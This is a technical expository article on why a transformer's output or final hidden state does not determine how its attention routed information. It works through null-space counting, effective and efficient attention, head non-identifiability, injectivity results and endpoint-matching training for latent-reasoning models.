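# Why Matching a Network's Output or Final Hidden State Does Not Identify How Attention Routed the Information

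## What would it mean to identify the routing inside a network?

Present-day language models run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most of its arithmetic works on one position in the sequence at a time. Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. Without attention, the vector for the pronoun "it" could not receive any information from the noun the pronoun stands for.

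Routing means which earlier tokens supplied the information used at a given position, and through which heads and layers. Whether a model worked through its reasoning steps or guessed the answer from the question is a matter of routing. Often the only evidence available is the answer or the last vector the model computed before answering. Many different routes can produce the same vector, so matching the answer or the vector may not identify the route. Whether it does depends on what the observer can see and is willing to assume.

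### How attention moves information

The basic unit is the attention head. For each token, a head multiplies the token's current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $t$, it takes the dot product of the query at $t$ with the key of every source token, which gives each source a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. These shares are the attention weights, and the head uses them to average the value vectors. In the notation that Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, use for the dimension $d_q$ of the query vectors, the weights and the output are

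$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_q})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_q})}, \qquad \text{output}_t = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, v_i .$$

In attention, queries and keys determine how much each source token contributes, and values determine what it contributes. In a model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it.

A layer contains several attention heads. It transforms each head's output separately and adds the results. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the same arithmetic as the usual textbook description, in which the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix. Each position also has a running sum, the residual stream, to which every head and every feed-forward block (a small network that works on one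 position at a time) adds its output. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from that sum, so information can travel in hops. For example, a head in layer 3 may copy something from the second token to the fifth, and a head in layer 10 may copy it from there to the last.

The model predicts the next token from the endpoint hidden state $h_L$, which is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) gives the predicted distribution as $\text{softmax}(W_u \cdot \text{norm}(h_L))$, where "norm" rescales the vector and the matrix $W_u$ gives one score to each token in the vocabulary. Whatever the earlier tokens contribute to the prediction has to pass through $h_L$ as part of a single sum, which does not show which token each contribution came from.

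An attention head's output does not always determine its attention weights. If a head draws on two source tokens that both have the value vector (2, 1), its output is (2, 1) whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, or any other split. If the second token's value vector is instead (0, 3), the first split gives (1.8, 1.2) and the even split gives (1, 2). Given the value vectors, the first token's weight is then half the output's first coordinate. Exact duplicates are rare in trained networks, but the same ambiguity arises when some value vectors are weighted combinations of others, which is guaranteed in a long enough sequence.

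Which head carried the information can be just as uncertain as which token supplied it. Two heads that compute the same scores give the same weights on every input, and only the sum of their outputs reaches the residual stream. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) uses this to prove that different parameter settings of a multi-head layer can compute the same function.

### Identifiability in statistics and in networks

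Statisticians call a model's parameters identifiable if different parameter values always generate different distributions of the data. If the data depend only on the sum of two parameters, even unlimited data can determine only the sum. In *On Structural Identifiability*, Bellman and Åström (1970) adapted this idea to systems with hidden inner workings. They asked how much measurements of inputs and outputs reveal about a system's internal structure, and which experiments would uniquely determine its internal couplings. Their main examples were compartmental models, such as those describing how a drug passes between blood and tissue. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural identifiability from practical identifiability, which concerns the quality and quantity of the data. More or better data cannot make a structurally unidentifiable model identifiable, and a good fit is not evidence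 that a model is structurally identifiable.

The definition carries over to routing with little change. Let $M$ be the set of candidate networks, each with its input, that an investigator is willing to consider. Let $O(m)$ be what the investigator observes of candidate $m$, and $R(m)$ its routing. The routing is identifiable if

$$O(m) = O(m') \;\Rightarrow\; R(m) = R(m') \quad \text{for all } m, m' \in M .$$

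Two candidates that agree in $O$ but differ in $R$ are enough to refute the claim. Identification gets easier as $O$ grows or $M$ shrinks, so an answer is meaningful only when both are specified.

In the tiny case, whether the weights are identifiable depends on $M$. If the two tokens share a key as well as a value vector, the head must give them equal scores, so the only split it can produce is 0.5 and 0.5. The weights are then identifiable if $M$ admits only weights that the query-key step can produce, but not if it admits any pair of positive shares. The published disagreement is also about which rival weights to admit. Brunner and colleagues call the weights for a given input identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they count any valid shares as rivals. Bhardwaj and colleagues object that a rival must also come out of the query-key multiplication, whose limited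 dimension excludes some valid shares.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, has met the same problem at a larger scale. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, a task small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found many sub-networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each. Researchers seldom state their $M$. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined a small, hand-picked sample of ten interpretability papers. None had a section on the assumptions under which its causal claim follows, though six discussed such assumptions in part.

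Discussions of attention often conflate three settings in which $O$ and $M$ are quite different. The investigator may be able to inspect the network's internals, may see only its external behavior, or may know only what its designers trained it to do.

### With the weights and the input in hand

Anyone who has a network's parameters and input can run it and record every attention weight in every head, so there is no need to infer them. Brunner and colleagues stress that attention weights, unlike parameters, change with the input. Their finding that the weights are often unidentifiable means that a head's output does not determine them, which can be true even when the weights are known.

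An attention weight may not measure how much a token contributes. In the tiny case, the recorded weights may be 0.9 and 0.1, yet shifting nearly all the weight to the second token would change nothing downstream. A large weight can also multiply a value vector that adds almost nothing. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) studies models that reason about images partly in latent tokens, which are continuous vectors that take the place of written reasoning steps. In one such model, the answer tokens gave the latent positions 0.24% of their attention on average. When the experimenters replaced the latent vectors with zeros, the share rose about sixfold, to 1.43%. The percentage therefore cannot measure how much useful information came from those positions, which the experimenters tested with interventions instead.

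### With only outputs or endpoint states

An outside observer has to infer the routing, and how much they can infer depends heavily on how much they observe. One output for one input provides very little evidence, but the complete input-output function (the output for every possible input) can be enough to determine the attention scores, at least in simplified networks.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, show how for a single layer with several heads. Their observer may feed in any sequence of vectors and sees one number, computed at the final token. The trick is to submit one altered token followed by $m$ copies of a base token. As $m$ grows, the altered token's share of the attention shrinks, and in head $h$ the share is $r_h/(m + r_h)$, where $r_h$ depends on how strongly that head scores the altered token against the base token. The total response,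 less a constant, is

$$\mathcal{R}(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $c_h$ is the difference between the two tokens' values in head $h$. Each head contributes a term with its own $r_h$, so $2H$ different values of $m$ suffice to separate $H$ heads. Further queries establish which term belongs to which head when the vectors change. For tokens of dimension $d$ the whole procedure takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries, or 125 for two heads and four dimensions. It recovers every head except for the ambiguity already noted: heads with identical scores merge into one, and a merged head whose contributions cancel disappears.

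Routing is harder to identify in a deep network, but identifying it is still possible in some cases. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, studies stacks of single-head attention layers with no feed-forward blocks or residual stream. For softmax attention, the input-output function determines every layer's scores, expressed in the coordinates of the original input, for all parameter settings outside a thin exceptional set. The proof uses inputs whose tokens are a distance of order $\varepsilon$ apart, for small $\varepsilon$. A layer moves the average of such tokens by order $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks the differences between them to order $\varepsilon^3$. The layers' effects on the final average therefore begin at orders 2, 6, 18 and so on in $\varepsilon$, and one can work out the first layer, subtract its effect exactly, and go on to the next.

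The same shrinkage makes the recovery sensitive to noise. In one of Konda's numerical tests, every parameter was known except one in the last layer. Raising the noise on the output from about $10^{-10}$ to about $10^{-7}$ raised the relative error of the estimate from 0.5% to 131%. For some stacks, no amount of precision would help. If some layer maps every input to a set of identical token vectors, all later layers average identical vectors, as in the tiny case. Their scores then have no effect, and an observer of inputs and outputs could not tell whether they are zero.

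These positive results do not contradict Brunner and colleagues, who ask about a head's output for a single input. But the results require demanding conditions. The observer in Kim and Kim can submit arbitrary vectors, while a person typing text can submit only vectors from the model's vocabulary. Konda leaves multi-head stacks with residual connections, which language models use, to future work.

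### With only a training objective

Developers usually choose a loss rather than specify a model's weights or complete function. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's outputs or hidden states are from a target on the training examples, and developers adjust the weights until it is small. The set $M$ is now every network that achieves a small loss, and the question is whether they all route information in the same way.

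In the tiny case, a network can produce the target value (2, 1) by drawing almost entirely on the first token or almost entirely on the second, and the loss is zero either way. After training, developers can compute their network's attention weights, but they could not have predicted those weights from the loss. The same applies to endpoint matching, in which a model learns to reproduce a teacher's endpoint hidden state. According to the analysis in *MUX* (2026), such a loss constrains only the aggregate hidden state that produces the answer.

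According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), if two models behave identically, then under certain nondegeneracy assumptions their final-layer states are related by an invertible affine map, meaning that a change of coordinates and a shift turn one model's states into the other's. Their final states therefore contain the same information in the same arrangement, up to that map. The theorem puts no condition on the heads and layers that produced those states.

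### What the endpoint reveals about the input

A recent theorem seems at first to settle the whole matter in favour of the endpoint. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely lead a language model to different endpoint hidden states. A map with this property is injective. Write $r(s;\theta)$ for the endpoint state that a network with parameters $\theta$ computes from prompt $s$. The theorem covers text-generating transformers with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. If training starts from random parameters and takes any finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, then with probability one

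$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta).$$

For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their endpoint states is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose parameters that separate the two prompts, for example by making one head attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Random initial parameters therefore give the prompts different endpoint states with probability one. Training does not make these states equal either, because a gradient step is smooth and locally reversible almost everywhere, so it cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

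Experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the endpoint states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided in any of the models they tried. Collisions can be created deliberately, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same embedding vector, and can also result from coarse rounding. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem from hidden states to the full distribution over next tokens, with the same reservations about finite precision.

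Injectivity means that the final hidden state uniquely identifies the prompt. To find the prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later token. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, use the same information with a different search and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly in their most thorough setting. Exact recovery from the final state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

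If a network's weights are known, injectivity makes the routing recoverable in principle, because the final hidden state determines the prompt and running the network again on that prompt yields every attention weight. Without the weights, that second run isn't possible. Injectivity concerns different prompts in one network, so it doesn't settle whether different networks can reach the same final hidden state on one prompt by different routes. Two parameter settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ may satisfy $r(s;\theta) = r(s;\theta')$ while their heads draw on different tokens.

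A trace of a token in the final hidden state does not show that the answer depended on that token. The injectivity theorem guarantees only that different inputs give final states that are not exactly equal, and the difference may be far too small to change the predicted word. The trace may have arrived directly or in several hops through other positions. Almost every parameter setting is injective, including settings that route information quite differently, so knowing that a student model and its teacher are both injective gives no reason to think that they use the same tokens.

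## Can one attention layer give the same output from different attention weights?

When a head attends to enough tokens, more than one set of attention weights almost always gives the same output. Brunner and colleagues proved this for an observer who knows the value vectors and the head's output for one input, but not the weights. Their proof uses only linear algebra and also shows how much the weights can vary.

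### Counting the free directions

Suppose a head at one position attends to $n$ tokens with weights $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, written as a row. Let row $i$ of the matrix $T$ be token $i$'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, which is what the token would contribute if it had all the weight. The head then adds $aT$ to the residual stream. If we stack the weight rows for all positions into a matrix $A$, the head's outputs are the rows of $AT$.

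Replacing $a$ with $a + \tilde a$ leaves the output unchanged exactly when $\tilde a T = 0$. These changes $\tilde a$ form the null space. Its dimension, the number of independent directions in it, is $n - \text{rank}(T)$, where $\text{rank}(T)$ is the number of linearly independent rows of $T$.

The head's architecture limits this rank. In Brunner and colleagues' notation $T = E W^V H$. The matrix $E$ holds the tokens' current vectors, $W^V$ compresses each of them to a value vector of $d_v$ numbers, and $H$ expands the result to the width of the residual stream. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so

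$$\text{rank}(T) \le \min(n, d_v), \qquad \dim(\text{null space}) \ge n - d_v \quad \text{if } n > d_v .$$

In BERT-Base, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, each attention head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so with 512 tokens the null space has at least 512 − 64 = 448 dimensions.

Attention weights must also be positive and sum to 1. To preserve the sum, the entries of $\tilde a$ must add up to zero. This is one more linear equation, equivalent to adding a column of ones to $T$, and it removes at most one dimension. At least

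$$n - d_v - 1 = 512 - 64 - 1 = 447$$

free directions remain. Positivity removes none of them. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every weight can fall a little, and one can move from $a$ along $\lambda\tilde a$ until the first weight reaches zero, at

$$\lambda_{\max} = \min_{i:\,\tilde a_i < 0} \frac{a_i}{-\tilde a_i} .$$

Every point along the way is a valid set of attention weights that gives the same output. The rest of the network receives only that output from the head, so the prediction is also the same.

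The alternatives can be very different from the original weights. When the first weight reaches zero, one can drop that token and repeat the procedure with the rest until no free direction is left. This is the argument behind Carathéodory's theorem, and it shows that at most $d_v + 1$ tokens are enough to reproduce the output. In the BERT example, some valid weighting produces exactly the same output from 65 tokens and gives the other 447 zero weight.

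When the input has at most $d_v + 1$ tokens, the rows of $T$ with its extra column of ones can be linearly independent, and then the output determines the weights. An algorithm in *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) recovers a head's weights this way, by inverting the matrix of value vectors with a column of ones. In a model that generates text, $n$ counts only the tokens up to the current position. One head may therefore have identifiable weights early in a prompt and unidentifiable weights later, with at least one free direction for each token beyond $d_v + 1$.

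The formula gives the minimum freedom, and there is more if some value vectors happen to be linear combinations of others. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the rank in a one-layer transformer they trained on film reviews. The rank closely followed the bound, rising with review length up to 64 tokens and staying at 64 for longer reviews.

### A head with three tokens

Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose one-dimensional value vectors are 0, 1 and 2. Here $n = 3$ and $d_v = 1$, so the weights can change along one direction without changing the output, while still summing to 1. The weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 2 = 1$, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give $0.2 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 1$. They differ by 0.15 times $(1, -2, 1)$, which moves weight from the middle token equally to the two outer tokens and so doesn't change the weighted average.

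Moving both ways along this direction gives every weighting from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0, 0.5). The middle token supplies the whole output in the first of these and none of it in the last. An observer who knows the three values and sees the output 1 cannot tell which weighting produced it.

The freedom usually shrinks when attention is close to one-hot, meaning that one token has nearly all the weight. The weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give an output of 0.03. The free direction is still $(1, -2, 1)$, but two of the weights are almost zero and can't fall much, so the first token's weight can only lie between 0.97 and 0.985. At (1, 0, 0) the output is 0, and no other weights give that output because any weight on the 1 or the 2 would raise it.

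Even one-hot attention weights are not always unique. For example, when the weights are (0, 1, 0), the two outer tokens can produce the same output without the middle one. According to Brunner and colleagues, a one-hot row has an alternative only if some free direction has its only negative entry at the attended token. This means the attended token's value vector must be a weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

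### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They split each row of $A$ into a component $A^{\parallel}$ inside the null space of $T$ and a component $A^{\perp}$ perpendicular to it. Since $A^{\parallel}T = 0$,

$$AT = (A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp})T = A^{\perp}T .$$

They call $A^{\perp}$ effective attention. In the three-token example, the null space of $T$ consists of all $\tilde a$ with $\tilde a_2 + 2\tilde a_3 = 0$, and the line through (0, 1, 2) is perpendicular to it. Projecting either set of weights onto that line gives

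$$\frac{1}{0^2 + 1^2 + 2^2}\,(0, 1, 2) = (0,\ 0.2,\ 0.4),$$

where the numerator is the head's output.

The two results agree because, for given value vectors, all attention weights that produce the same output have the same effective attention. Effective attention is therefore identifiable, but it adds no information about the routing beyond the output and the value vectors. It is one of the weightings that produce that output, and the head may have used any of them.

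Effective attention is also hard to read as a set of shares. The entries (0, 0.2, 0.4) sum to 0.6. Some entries can be negative, and some can exceed 1, as Sun and Marasović (2021) note in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. A token with an entry of zero can still affect the output. The first token has an effective weight of 0, but if the head dropped that token and rescaled the remaining attention weights (0.5, 0.25) to sum to 1, its output would rise from 1 to 4/3.

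Effective attention also changes when the same constant is added to every value. Adding 1 to all three values raises the output by exactly 1 for any weights, so the same alternative weights still produce matching outputs. But effective attention changes from (0, 0.2, 0.4) to about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43).

### What effective attention changes in BERT

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two are the same, as the theory requires, and beyond that their correlation falls as passages get longer.

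Effective attention also changed which tokens seemed to matter. BERT's input begins with a classification token and has a separator token after each segment of text. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found that raw attention favours the classification token in early layers, separators in middle layers, and periods and commas in late layers. In effective attention, the separator peak and the sharp punctuation peak between layers 10 and 12 disappear. Much of the weight that BERT's middle layers place on separators therefore lies in the null space. This fits Clark and colleagues' earlier gradient-based proposal that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply.

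In one head of layer 4, the weight on the classification token vanished as well. The largest off-diagonal effective weight then linked the verb "make" to the pronoun "them", 48 positions away, which refers to the same people as the verb's object. Brunner and colleagues warned against reading much into a single example.

Sun and Marasović tested the idea more systematically. They trained BERT on five standard language tasks with ordinary attention and substituted effective attention at test time. A classifier sorted 1,000 attention matrices per task by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which appear when most positions attend to the same token, became less common in all five tasks. In a task on whether one sentence follows from another, they fell from 27.9% of matrices to 11.5%. Blocks, which appear when tokens attend within their own sentence, rose from 4.5% to 32.6%.

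In this study, separators and punctuation lost attention weight, while nouns, verbs and pronouns gained it. Separators did not lose weight in sentiment classification, the only one of the five tasks with single sentences rather than pairs as input. This may be because shorter inputs leave a smaller null space.

The classification token kept its weight, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested from their one example. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), who instead measured the length of each weighted value vector, had found that the classification token also contributed little. Sun and Marasović left that disagreement for later work. They also point out a practical drawback, since the method needs a separate matrix factorization for each of BERT's 144 heads on every input.

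A similar pattern appears in recent models, with a different explanation. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and other text-generating models, in which the first token often receives a large share of the attention. They measure how far each token pushes the output $o$ in the direction it finally takes:

$$c_i = a_i\,\frac{\lVert v_i\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(o, v_i) .$$

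These contributions sum to 1, and a token with a negative contribution opposes the output. By this measure the first token contributes very little. But its value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, so attending to it cancels part of what they add and keeps the head from changing the residual stream much.

Contribution weights are computed from the recorded attention weights, so the output alone does not determine them. In the three-token example, attention weights of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) give contribution weights of (0, 0.5, 0.5), and attention weights of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give (0, 0.2, 0.8). Contribution weights can distinguish two routes that effective attention treats as the same, but computing them requires the attention weights.

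### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that effective attention is not a probability distribution and is therefore hard to interpret as a mixture of tokens. Their alternative, efficient attention, removes only the directions that preserve both the output and the sum of the weights. It projects the weights perpendicular to the null space of $T$ with its column of ones. In the three-token example, subtracting the component along $(1, -2, 1)$ turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The entries now sum to 1, and adding a constant to all the values no longer changes the result.

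Efficient attention can have negative entries, although Naim and Asher also claim that it never does. For example, the weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an efficient version of about (0.758, 0.333, −0.092). Their proof, by induction on the number of tokens, is correct for two tokens. The step to a larger number fails because it removes one weight and applies the earlier result to the rest, which no longer sum to 1 as that result requires.

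| Weights on the values 0, 1, 2 | Output | Effective attention | Efficient attention | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 1 | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0, 0.2, 0.8) |
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.15 | (0, 0.03, 0.06) | (0.758, 0.333, −0.092) | (0, 0.333, 0.667) |

One could get a true distribution by choosing the shortest vector among the valid alternatives. For the last row of the table, that vector is (0.85, 0.15, 0). Brunner and colleagues considered this option but did not adopt it because the result is no longer perpendicular to the null space, so it again includes parts that do not affect the output.

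Naim and Asher tested their method on four text-classification datasets, using small models with one attention layer between an encoder and a decoder. Replacing the raw weights with efficient ones left the predictions almost unchanged, with average distances between 0.0016 and 0.0051 on a standard measure. This result follows from the algebra, apart from rounding, so the experiment mainly checks the computation. Replacing each weight $a_i$ with $1 - a_i$ moved the predictions by 0.06 to 0.18. Unless rescaled, these weights sum to $n - 1$ rather than 1, so no attention head can produce them.

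Efficient attention solves the same problem as effective attention with a better convention, giving all weightings that produce the same output the same representation. Someone who sees only the output still cannot tell whether the head used (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which matters for the long-running dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions.

### Can queries and keys produce the alternatives?

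The alternatives so far need not meet the requirement of Bhardwaj and colleagues that queries and keys can produce them. This requirement matters because the matrix of scores,

$$S = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_q}},$$

has a rank of at most $d_k$, the number of entries in a key vector, which is 64 in the standard design. An alternative matrix of weights is relevant only if some score matrix of rank at most $d_k$ produces it.

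Bhardwaj and colleagues first prove that in attention without softmax, where the scores themselves serve as weights, different weights can give the same output even under the rank limit. Since $A$ has rank at most $d_k$, every row is a combination of some fixed set of $d_k$ rows. Adding any null-space vectors to those $d_k$ rows and rebuilding the other rows with the same coefficients gives a new matrix that also has rank at most $d_k$. Each row changes only by a null-space vector, so the output is the same.

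Bhardwaj and colleagues prove less for attention with softmax. Any positive matrix of weights determines the scores up to one constant per row, because taking logarithms undoes the softmax. For an arbitrary alternative, the resulting score matrix can have rank as high as $n - 1$ even with the best choice of constants, which exceeds the head's maximum of $d_k$ if $n > d_k + 1$. They postulate that alternatives become harder to find as the key dimension shrinks. To test this, they constructed 1,000 random alternatives for each of a set of film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. All of the alternatives needed a score matrix of rank above 64, so the head could not have produced them.

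This experiment rules out the alternatives it sampled but gives little reason to think that no others exist. Low-rank matrices occupy zero volume among all matrices of a given size, so random sampling would almost certainly miss them even if there were infinitely many.

Counting unknowns suggests that different attention weights can give the same output. With 100 tokens and $d_k = d_v = 64$, the queries and keys contain 12,800 numbers. Of these, 4,160 are redundant because they only change coordinates or shift all the keys together, which leaves the weights unchanged. Preserving the head's output at every position imposes 6,400 equations, leaving 2,240 degrees of freedom. Without the rank limit set by the key dimension, the count is 3,500, so the limit reduces the freedom but doesn't remove it. Such counts are not proofs, because equations can conflict in special cases.

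The count assumes that both queries and keys can change. For a single position, free keys remove the restriction, even if $d_k = 1$. If the query is 1 and each key is the logarithm of the desired weight, softmax returns exactly those weights. The rank limit matters only because many positions share the same keys.

If the observer knows the keys and only the query can vary, the problem is much more constrained. Each position then has $d_k$ unknowns and $d_v$ equations, and since the two are usually equal, one expects isolated solutions rather than a continuous family. In the three-token example with single-number keys, the answer depends on what the keys are:

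- If the keys are 0, 1 and 2, the weights are proportional to $1$, $e^{q}$ and $e^{2q}$ for a query $q$. The output rises steadily with $q$ and equals 1 only at $q = 0$, where the weights are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The output determines the weights, and the head cannot produce (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) or (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) at all.
- If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, a query of about 0.69 gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and a query of about −0.69 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Every query produces the output 1, so the output provides no information about the weights.

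A small change in the query changes the output only if keys and values vary together across the tokens, with each token weighted by its attention. In the second case they do not, because the two outer tokens have the same key and their values are equally far from the middle token's value, in opposite directions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two changes to the architecture. The first is to use shorter keys, which tightens the rank limit. The second is to make each head's value vectors as wide as the token embeddings, 512 numbers instead of 64, and to add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a trained model with the second change, the null space stayed empty up to about 380 tokens, short of the 512 that the dimensions allow, perhaps because words that occur together have similar vectors.

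Neither change reduced accuracy much across ten text-classification datasets. On film reviews, with keys of 64 numbers, the standard model classified 80.3% correctly and the wider model 87.7%. With keys of a single number, they classified 88.4% and 88.8% correctly. These were small single-layer classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

### Which head supplied what

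A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so different head outputs can give the same total. If two heads together contribute 7, they may have contributed 3 and 4, or 10 and −3. Someone who sees only the total and does not know the weight matrices cannot tell which.

Heads with identical attention scores can divide their combined output between them in any proportion without changing the layer's output. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes splitting one head into two, with outputs scaled by $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$.

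An appendix to *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a case in which the attention patterns differ as well. Suppose one head reads only token 1 and transforms it with a matrix $A_1$, while another reads only token 2 and transforms it with $A_2$. Two heads that each read both tokens can produce the same sum. For example, let one head use weights 3/4 and 1/4 with the matrix $1.5A_1 - 0.5A_2$, and let the other use 1/4 and 3/4 with $1.5A_2 - 0.5A_1$. Token 1 then contributes

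$$\tfrac34(1.5A_1 - 0.5A_2) + \tfrac14(1.5A_2 - 0.5A_1) = A_1$$

in total, and token 2 contributes $A_2$ by the same arithmetic. The heads look specialized in one version and unspecialized in the other. Each token's total contribution to the layer is the same in both, so here only the division among heads is ambiguous.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, calls this problem head-channel non-identifiability and states a theorem that no linear map applied after the sum can recover a particular head's contribution. Cirrincione argues that the feed-forward block that follows cannot separate the heads either, because it receives only the mixture.

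Read literally, the theorem is false for the standard design. In BERT, the 12 heads output $12 \times 64 = 768$ numbers in total, which is also the width of the residual stream. The layer multiplies them by a square matrix, which almost always has an inverse. Anyone who knows the matrix and sees the layer's sum can therefore recover each head's output.

Cirrincione concedes in a remark that the combined map is generically one-to-one, but says that the sum loses a canonical way of assigning its components to heads. The proof of the theorem needs two different outputs of one head that the head's output matrix turns into the same contribution. No such pair exists for a 64-by-768 output matrix of rank 64, which always turns different outputs into different contributions.

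Cirrincione also counts 704 ambiguous numbers per token, or 360,448 for a sequence of 512 tokens, which is the size of the other 11 heads' outputs. This count measures the uncertainty only if nothing ties those outputs to the observed sum. With a known invertible matrix, no uncertainty remains. A numerical test on random matrices of BERT's size confirmed, to within rounding error, that changing the coordinates inside a head leaves the layer's output unchanged. Such a change also leaves each head's contribution unchanged, so the test is irrelevant to which head supplied what.

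A sum alone still does not determine its parts. This matters more when the observer sees only the residual stream, not one layer's attention output. In a 12-layer model, the final hidden state is, apart from rescaling, a sum of 25 vectors: the token's initial embedding and one output from each of the 12 attention layers and 12 feed-forward blocks. Knowing the output matrices is not enough to recover these 25 vectors, each with 768 numbers, from the 768 numbers in their sum.

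Even if we could recover each head's output from the layer's output, we still could not tell which tokens the head attended to. With 512 tokens, each BERT head's attention weights at every position can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the head's output. Across the layer's 12 heads, that makes at least 5,364 directions per position.

### One input or many

This freedom in the attention weights applies to a single input. The same parameters produce the weights for every input, so each additional input gives an observer more equations without adding unknowns.

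Kim and Kim also prove that their single layer's outputs for all three-token sequences determine its heads, with the same exceptions for heads that merge or cancel. Three tokens are enough even when the layer has many heads, because the observer may choose any vectors as tokens.

Sarangi and colleagues show that if the observer also sees the output of every layer in a stack, $d(2h+1) + 1$ suitably chosen inputs determine what each layer computes, for almost all parameter settings. Here $d$ is the token dimension and $h$ is the largest number of heads in a layer. For BERT's dimensions, that is 19,201 inputs. The result is for stacks without feed-forward blocks or normalization.

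The inputs must also vary enough. Konda expands the output of a stack of single-head softmax layers as a power series for inputs near zero. The last layer's scores first affect the terms of degree 3 for one layer, 7 for two, 19 for three and 55 for four, so an observer who measures only lower-degree terms cannot detect them.

Noise in the outputs also limits how accurately the parameters can be recovered. Kim and Kim show that if the output error is small enough and the heads differ clearly enough, the error in the recovered parameters is at most a constant times the output error. The constant depends on the network, and they construct a pair of heads to show that no single constant works for all networks, even when the heads have different scores and neither is idle.

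## Does training a model to match a final hidden state fix which tokens it uses?

A head's null space depends on its value vectors. In endpoint matching, developers choose a target only for the hidden state just before the answer, and the value vectors change during training along with the rest of the model.

Training a model to match a final hidden state does not in general fix which tokens it uses. *MUX* proves, for a simplified network with a single attention average, that the answer position can match its target while giving almost no attention to the tokens that should carry the reasoning, as long as the other tokens can supply the target. If the other tokens cannot supply it, a good match requires some attention to the reasoning tokens, and a short calculation gives a lower bound on how much.

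### Models that reason in latent tokens

Language models often solve a multi-step problem better if they first write out the steps. Writing them out is slow, because the model produces one token at a time and many of those tokens only make the text fluent. A latent reasoning model replaces the written steps with latent tokens, which it feeds back as inputs.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, which much of the later work builds on. After reading the question, the model uses its last hidden state as the input vector at the next position instead of turning it into a word. It repeats this a fixed number of times and then goes back to producing text. Each latent token therefore requires a full pass through the network.

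Training a model to reason with latent tokens is hard because nobody knows what those tokens should contain. Coconut starts from solutions written in words and gradually removes the words. At stage $k$, latent tokens replace the first $k$ steps, and the model learns to predict the remaining text. The loss excludes the question and the latent positions. Hao and colleagues stress that this objective trains latent tokens to help predict later text, not to compress the steps they replaced. Once latent tokens have replaced every step, the only text left to predict is the answer.

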